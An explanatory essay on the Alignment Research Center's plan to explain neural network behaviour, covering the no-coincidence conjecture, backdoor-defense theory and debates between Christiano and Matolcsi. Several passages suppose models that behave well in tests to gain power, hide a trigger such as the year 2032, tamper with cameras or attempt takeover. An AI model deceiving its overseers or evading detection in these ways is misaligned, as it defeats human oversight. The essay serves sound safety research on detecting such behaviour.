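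Other coincidences need no reason. Hilton points out that 10 bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and only a much larger number would need explaining. A network with billions of weights will contain a great many coincidences of this size, so a search that required a reason for every one would never end.

Eric Neyman made the principle precise in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). This version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

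Take n = 20. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance (2⁻²⁰) of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros. The expected number of such cases is 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2²⁰, or about a million. The probability that there are none is

(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−1,048,576)

For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

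A circuit can't plausibly have this property by chance. Neyman suggests circuits with n² layers of n small gates. For n = 20, specifying all the gates and wiring takes at most about 231,000 bits, so there are at most 2^231,000 such circuits. The probability above is about 2^(−1,500,000), so the expected number of circuits with the property by chance is effectively zero. Yet some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit and so turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones.

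Neyman conjectures that a fast program, V, can check reasons of this kind. V takes a circuit and some advice, π, as input. For every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. Running the circuit on random inputs would not work instead, because for large n, finding an input that breaks the rule would take far too long.

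V may also accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Then only 2ⁿ distinct cases matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property. The expected number of violations is one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. Such a circuit can have the property for no further reason, so V has to accept this structure as a sufficient explanation, even though about 63% of these circuits lack the property.

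An explanation can therefore be complete in ARC's sense, making the property unsurprising, without showing that the property holds. A 37% chance that a model has no dangerous inputs would do little to reassure anyone deploying it.

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Allowing V some mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out a single circuit that has the property by extreme luck. If the conjecture were false, ARC might stop believing that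 neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

### From circuits to neural networks

An advantage of reversible circuits is that random ones behave much like random functions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) studied when random neural networks do too. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed values.

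ReLU fails this test because it is never negative. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, their correlation is about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting about 0.40 from every ReLU output solves the problem. Tanh, which is positive and negative equally often, needs no correction.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It concerns the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. This property is too common for the conjecture to hold as stated. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and about 37% of random networks should have the property by chance. No program could accept all of these and still reject 99% of networks. Using only half the outputs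 would repair the conjecture, because the expected number of inputs that make them all negative would then be 2^(n/2).

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They write that the original conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. But the networks in their version are untrained, so even a proof would provide little direct evidence about trained networks.

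### The Hadamard conjecture

Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, and the most awkward case he raises for it is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their columns. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the size must be a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and found none. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found.

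The presumption of independence makes the case look even stranger. In a random 4 × 4 grid, two rows agree in exactly half their columns with probability 3/8. Treating the six pairs of rows as independent gives an estimate of 2¹⁶ × (3/8)⁶, or about 182 Hadamard matrices, while the actual number is 768. For size 668, the same method gives an estimate of about 2^(−670,000), which is effectively a prediction that none exist.

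Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that Alpöge and several collaborators, working with Claude, found a Hadamard matrix of size 668 in August 2026, along with matrices for all the other missing sizes up to 2,000. Anyone can check the size-668 matrix with a few lines of code, but the announcement didn't explain how they found it. The Hadamard conjecture is now more believable, but there is still no known general reason for it to be true.

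A very short argument explains why Hadamard matrices exist for every size that is a power of 2. Four copies of a Hadamard matrix, one with its signs reversed, form another of twice the size. Mathematicians may yet find a similar argument for every multiple of 4. Until they do, the Hadamard conjecture shows how long people can search for the reason behind a simple and very surprising pattern without finding it.

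### Structure that nobody can find

Even if every surprising fact has a short reason, finding that reason may be infeasible. Cryptographic results imply that some networks contain structure that no efficient method can find by examining the finished weights. An efficient search would find nothing whether or not a network had such structure, so an empty result would not be evidence that the structure is absent.

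In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when it is still possible to defend against a backdoor. In their game, an attacker changes a function's behaviour on one input, the trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender gets the function and an input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender has a chance because the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

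If computing time is unlimited, whether the defender can succeed depends essentially on how varied the possible functions are. With realistic limits on computing, the defender can succeed whenever an efficient algorithm could learn the function from examples, roughly by learning a fresh version from ordinary inputs and checking whether it agrees with the suspect function. The paper also shows that defence is easier than learning for decision trees of limited size. But under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for all circuits of practical size.

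Trained networks fall somewhere in between. Training is a learning process, which gives some reason to hope they are easier to defend than arbitrary circuits. But nobody has shown that large models belong to a class that can be defended efficiently. Also, someone who can edit the finished weights isn't limited to networks that training would produce.

### Building the explanation during training

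ARC plans to address this by updating the explanation after every training step. The explanation would then record the reasons as they develop, so nobody would have to recover them from the finished weights.

In Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano sketches why finding an explanation could be feasible. He first assumes that an explanation never needs more parameters than the model. If training worked by trying models at random, finding the explanation by random search would then take no longer than finding the model. If training instead makes a series of small random changes and keeps the helpful ones, a change to the model must never require a larger change to the explanation. Christiano thinks an argument covering this case could plausibly be extended to gradient descent.

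Explanations aren't always smaller than what they explain, though. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But the only way to explain a correlation between cells might be to describe a moving pattern in a region of 250 cells. Christiano's solution is that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often appears by chance. Someone who uses as much computation to look for patterns as the simulation uses to run should therefore find the pattern.

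That works for common patterns, but a mechanism that acts on one input in a billion produces no large correlation, so the argument does not show that a search using the same amount of compute would find it. Christiano conjectures more generally that explaining a model takes no more compute than finding and running it. When he wrote the post, he had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case.

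Even if the conjecture is true, explaining a model could take as much compute as training it. According to Matolcsi, ARC hopes developers would need only a small, practical percentage of their training compute for this. He adds that a company might only be adapting a base model it had trained years earlier, in which case ARC would have missed the stage when most of the structure formed. Matolcsi thinks ARC would regard this as possibly fatal and might have to ask the company to start training again from scratch. Users who download a finished model from someone else would have the same problem.

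The explanation would also have to begin during pre-training, when the model is only learning to predict text. It would need to be general enough for developers to adapt it later to explain whatever behaviour worried them. Matolcsi finds this daunting.

Christiano argues that if no efficient method can find an explanation specific enough to distinguish keeping people safe from tampering with the sensors, there may be no efficient way to learn the distinction at all, even from perfectly labelled examples. ARC's question therefore matters for other approaches to safety too, though this is no reason to expect a favourable answer.

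### Whether ARC is playing a shell game

The Alignment Research Center anticipated the charge that it was playing a "shell game" by hiding the hard part of alignment inside the task of finding explanations. Christiano's main reply is that a formal definition of an explanation would turn a vague problem into a well-posed search. Much of the traditional difficulty in alignment is saying what people want from an AI. With a definition, researchers could apply gradient descent to the problem, or find out that it is intractable.

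This is a fair reply to the objection that nothing has been gained. It doesn't provide a stopping rule, because a score can show which of two explanations is better without showing whether a third would be better than both. One of ARC's two candidate rules compares the explanation with the optimisation that produced the behaviour, and the other requires estimates at least as accurate as sampling with the same compute. Either rule can miss a rare danger when compute is limited to a realistic amount, as earlier sections described.

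Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and says the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other, which has less than even odds, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data and answering questions about them that sampling can't answer.

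He thinks this is worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. To illustrate the benefit, he suggests that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that he left because he thought the ambitious plan had about a 0% chance of working. He reports that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%. He admits that his figure may sound overconfident, but says the stakes are so high that raising it a few points out of modesty would have obliged him to stay. Christiano has since replied that ARC's answers are now bolder and easier to falsify, though perhaps no more comforting.

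Christiano and Matolcsi both expect the full plan to fail, and they disagree mostly about whether the remaining chance is worth pursuing. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi has said he would be very surprised by a method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic models. So far, all the AlgZoo networks on which ARC has matched or beaten sampling perform the same task.

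## Where the cost of the small details goes

Arbitrary learned facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no explanation inside the network. ARC calls these facts empirical regularities, and an explanation of the network has to take them as given. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that empirical regularities were his biggest fear about finding heuristic explanations, because ARC kept postponing its hardest questions until someone had dealt with these regularities.

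If an explanation can take some facts as given, someone has to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves well in every test. An explanation that simply took this regularity as given would be useless for telling a well-meaning model from one that is only pretending. The "Obama" example clearly needs no further explanation and good behaviour clearly does, but Matolcsi knew of no rule for separating such cases.

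### Directing a limited search

In 2025, ARC planned to use a scoring rule to measure how much each part of an explanation mattered, and an automated search to build the explanation piece by piece, starting with the easiest and most valuable pieces. This would avoid setting a cutoff for which details to explain. The search would have a fixed compute budget, and ARC hoped it would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

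Matolcsi gives the example of a model that knows and uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore use its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. There are a great many facts like this, so the search could run out of compute before it reached the fact that matters, for example that the model behaves well in tests because this helps it gain power.

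Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate a model's thinking from its picture of the world and explain only the thinking. Parts of that picture also matter for safety, such as the model's estimate of how likely it is to see a signal to start a coup. And the thinking may be full of quirks that the model can't explain, as human psychology is. Limiting the search to what the model "knows" would help, but Matolcsi wasn't sure the idea makes sense, and it certainly doesn't for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list. Working backwards from a catastrophe detector would give the search a direction, but he says ARC had no plan for doing this.

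A commenter replied that training already solves a similar problem. A network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, pears fall and so on, so it learns something more general, but it still memorises "Obama". Training to lower the loss determines which facts are treated in which way, and the commenter suggested that a good scoring rule for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that explanations face an extra difficulty. The search has to explain scheming even when scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, while ignoring the countless other things that don't affect it either, and lowering the loss doesn't distinguish scheming from those other things.

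Hilton at first hoped to postpone the issue by working on formally defined problems. After discussing it with others, he conceded that ARC can't avoid empirical regularities in any realistic application, because developers train every model worth worrying about on real-world data.

### Explaining everything in a closed system

In 2025, ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the chess players' rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that this plan had changed. He agreed that it was alarming, because anyone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact could accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

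ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, meaning one whose rules and inputs are all formally specified, such as two chess programs playing each other. If losing its queen makes one program 96.2% less likely to win, an estimator should be able to work out that figure from the two programs and the rules more accurately than by playing many games. ARC would learn facts from samples only when the inputs come from an unknown source, such as the public.

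This is a much larger task, as Christiano acknowledges. He thinks it is possible because structure and detail can be handled separately. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, he writes that ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but that the model's behaviour also contains "an exponential amount of unstructured detail". The estimator would handle this detail by running for longer.

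ARC used to write the estimate of a quantity X, given an explanation π, as G(X | π), but now writes G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a random network, π can be empty and the estimate should improve as m grows. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single π, about as large as the network, that covers all the learned structure. The rest should then behave like a random quantity, and increasing m should handle it too.

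Christiano concludes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer needs to choose which structure to include in the explanation, π, since π has room for all of it. ARC gives two reasons for limiting π to about the size of the network. Developers would have to update π as quickly as the network during training, and it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object's structure to be much larger than the object itself.

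### A circuit with 1,024 cases

In the hypothetical circuit from the discussion of surprise accounting, for example, only ten of the 100 input bits affect the output. The output equals 1 for about 502 of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits, or 49%. Without advice, a mechanistic estimator would start at 50% and stay there, because checking even a few thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs hardly changes the average. A sampler would become more accurate than this estimator after about 2,500 runs.

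Suppose the advice now names the ten input bits that matter, which takes about 44 bits, but leaves out the 49%. The estimator finds that figure by checking all 1,024 cases. If the estimator is limited to 512 runs, it checks half the cases and assumes the rest are evenly split. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for circuits like this one, treating their 1,024 outputs as coin flips.

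| Runs | Sampling | Estimator with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

The estimator's relative advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where its squared error is a quarter of the sampler's. The Alignment Research Center uses this middle range to explain why the matching sampling principle requires an estimator only to match sampling. When there is enough compute to cover much of the random detail but not all of it, even a full understanding of the structure doesn't help much.

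The cost of the details can therefore go into the length of the advice, the computing time or the error that people tolerate:

| Where the cost goes | Advice | Runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the advice | 44 bits and a 1,024-bit table | 0 | 0 |
| Computing time | 44 bits | 1,024 | 0 |
| Tolerated error | 44 bits | 0 | 1.6 points |

If 40 bits mattered instead of ten, there would be about a trillion cases. The table would be far too long for the advice unless the circuit were enormous, and checking every case would take about a trillion runs. But the typical error from checking none of them would be only about 0.00005 percentage points, because so many coin flips almost always come out very close to even. More details can make an average easier to estimate if the details are independent, but they don't help find the one case in a trillion where something goes badly wrong.

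Structure left out of the advice can also be recovered with more computing time. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games without any training data. A short program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all its weights. This would be very short advice, but using it would mean repeating the whole training run. A longer program might produce the same weights faster. Winer suggests that advice could be a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last, but describes much of ARC's thinking on the subject as half-baked.

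### When chance details have a cause

The 49% needs no explanation if nobody selected the circuit for it. But if someone generated 1,024 random circuits of this kind and kept the one that output 1 least often, that circuit would typically output 1 in only about 45% of cases. The shortfall would come from the selection, not from anything in the circuit's structure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says the advice should then include this selection, even though it can't contain a short proof of it. An explanation built during training could record what training selected for, but the estimator would have to accept that record without checking it. If the estimator had to verify the advice instead, ARC would multiply its allowed computing time by about the size of the network. For a network with a trillion parameters, that means at least a trillion times as much computing time, which ARC doesn't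 expect to be feasible.

Training is also a form of selection, so ARC's accounting works only if the training record shows which apparently random details are there because they lowered the loss.

### Random questions and specific questions

The shortest way to deal with the 1,024 cases would be to put the answer itself in the advice, since the number 502 takes only about ten bits. The matching sampling principle rules this out by making the question random. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a table of answers to every possible question would exceed the length limit if there were enough questions.

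This makes the principle's guarantee an average over questions, which allows bad failures on individual questions. Suppose the answers are probabilities and the standard is an average squared error of 0.0001, which a sampler could reach with about 2,500 runs. An estimator could still meet the standard if it answered 0 when the truth is 1 on one question in 10,000 and got the others exactly right. Picking out one question in 10,000 takes only 14 bits.

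ARC can't simply require accuracy on every question, because a question could contain an arbitrary program, and advice written beforehand couldn't explain that program's structure. Christiano answers that a specific n-bit question may need another n bits of advice.

The circuit shows why. If someone picks 502 of the 1,024 cases at random and asks how often the output is 1, the answer will be close to 49%, so the default estimate of 50% is good. But someone who had already seen all the outputs could pick the 502 cases in which the output is 1. The default estimate would still be 50%, while the true answer would be 100%. Specifying those cases takes about 1,018 bits, and advice of about the same length would correct the estimate.

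For a safety question, the extra length may be acceptable. If the question is how often a catastrophe detector with a billion parameters would flag the outputs of a model with a trillion, describing the detector makes the explanation only about 0.1% longer. Finding the right extra advice is harder, because the general explanation doesn't have to contain it and someone has to search for it with this question in mind. This brings back a smaller version of Matolcsi's problem.

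Safety questions also aren't independent of the model, because developers would choose the question and then train the model until the estimated risk was low. This training could produce a model whose estimated risk is low but wrong, much as the person in the example found cases for which 50% was wrong. ARC would again rely on the record of training to correct the estimate.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives an example of a useful question, which is how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if developers investigated it. The estimate should rise sharply when a model begins trying to take over, although the estimator would never report that the model is doing so. Christiano notes that this fails if the model takes over in a way that an investigation wouldn't reveal.

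### Learning about the data from samples

Nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests. ARC accepts sampling for this purpose because nobody has optimised nature to look good or deceive people, whereas gradient descent has optimised the model to look good and possibly to deceive. The exception is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data.

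In Winer's simplest case, inputs come from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Researchers estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the average output for a normal distribution with that estimated mean. If the variance and true mean are both 1 and the function is f(x) = x², averaging f over T samples gives a squared error of 6/T, while estimating the mean first gives about 4/T.

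The gain can be much greater for rare events. If the mean is 0, about one input in 3.5 million exceeds 5. A set of 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no such input, but it is enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.01, and therefore the probability of exceeding 5 to within about 5%.

That accuracy depends on the distribution being normal. If one input in a million came from another source and always exceeded 5, the true probability would be about 4.5 times the estimate, and a sample of 10,000 would include one of those inputs only about 1% of the time. So the data can have its own long tail, even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

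When choosing which facts to take as given, Christiano prefers simple ones. A model can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" with a tiny part of its parameters. Treating "this model always behaves nicely" as a fact about the data would require assuming that the world produces only inputs on which the model behaves nicely. That hypothesis is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learning method would adopt it.

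This is a good answer to Matolcsi's original worry, but simple facts can also hide danger. "The year is never 2032" is short and true of today's training data. Together with a full account of the model's workings, it explains why a model waiting for 2032 behaves well. But someone would still have to ask the specific question of what happens when the date changes.

Christiano concedes that ARC must also choose which facts about the outside world to model. An AI agent may succeed because a calculator gives it correct results, for example, so the explanation has to include facts about calculators, websites and people. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which should include everything the model could have learned from the data. In the earlier example, the search would find facts about apples and the Moon, but it would not need to derive gravity unless this helped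 to predict the loss.

Matolcsi raised a related problem with explanations that rely on facts about goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. An explanation of an AI's success will need similar steps when the AI relies on other people or systems. But suppose the AI builds a second AI to guard a diamond. The statement "the second AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true whether the second AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Christiano agrees, and says ARC's plan doesn't guarantee that an aligned AI will align the systems it builds.

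### What ARC can answer so far

So far, ARC can match or beat sampling on some random problems, such as the wide random networks that Wu and colleagues studied, and on two very small trained networks. Christiano writes in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and that explaining a chess program would probably be as hard as explaining a language model. The only way to learn how many randomly generated maths problems GPT-5.6 can solve is still to run it on them.

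Another commenter there reports calculating the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights. The result, 0.953019, matches the sampled figure to all six decimal places. Such a close match is suspicious, because even a sample of 100 million random lists would have a sampling error of about 0.00002. The method may be sorting the errors on the sampled lists into categories instead of predicting how many there will be. The code is private, so outsiders can't check.

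ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, though Winer says the problem has recently gone from one nobody knew how to approach to a series of well-defined technical questions. Christiano is fairly optimistic about this part and expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in closed systems, such as a Python interpreter. AlgZoo's networks already allow a test in a closed system. Their inputs are fully specified, so ARC can't attribute a failure there to an empirical regularity.
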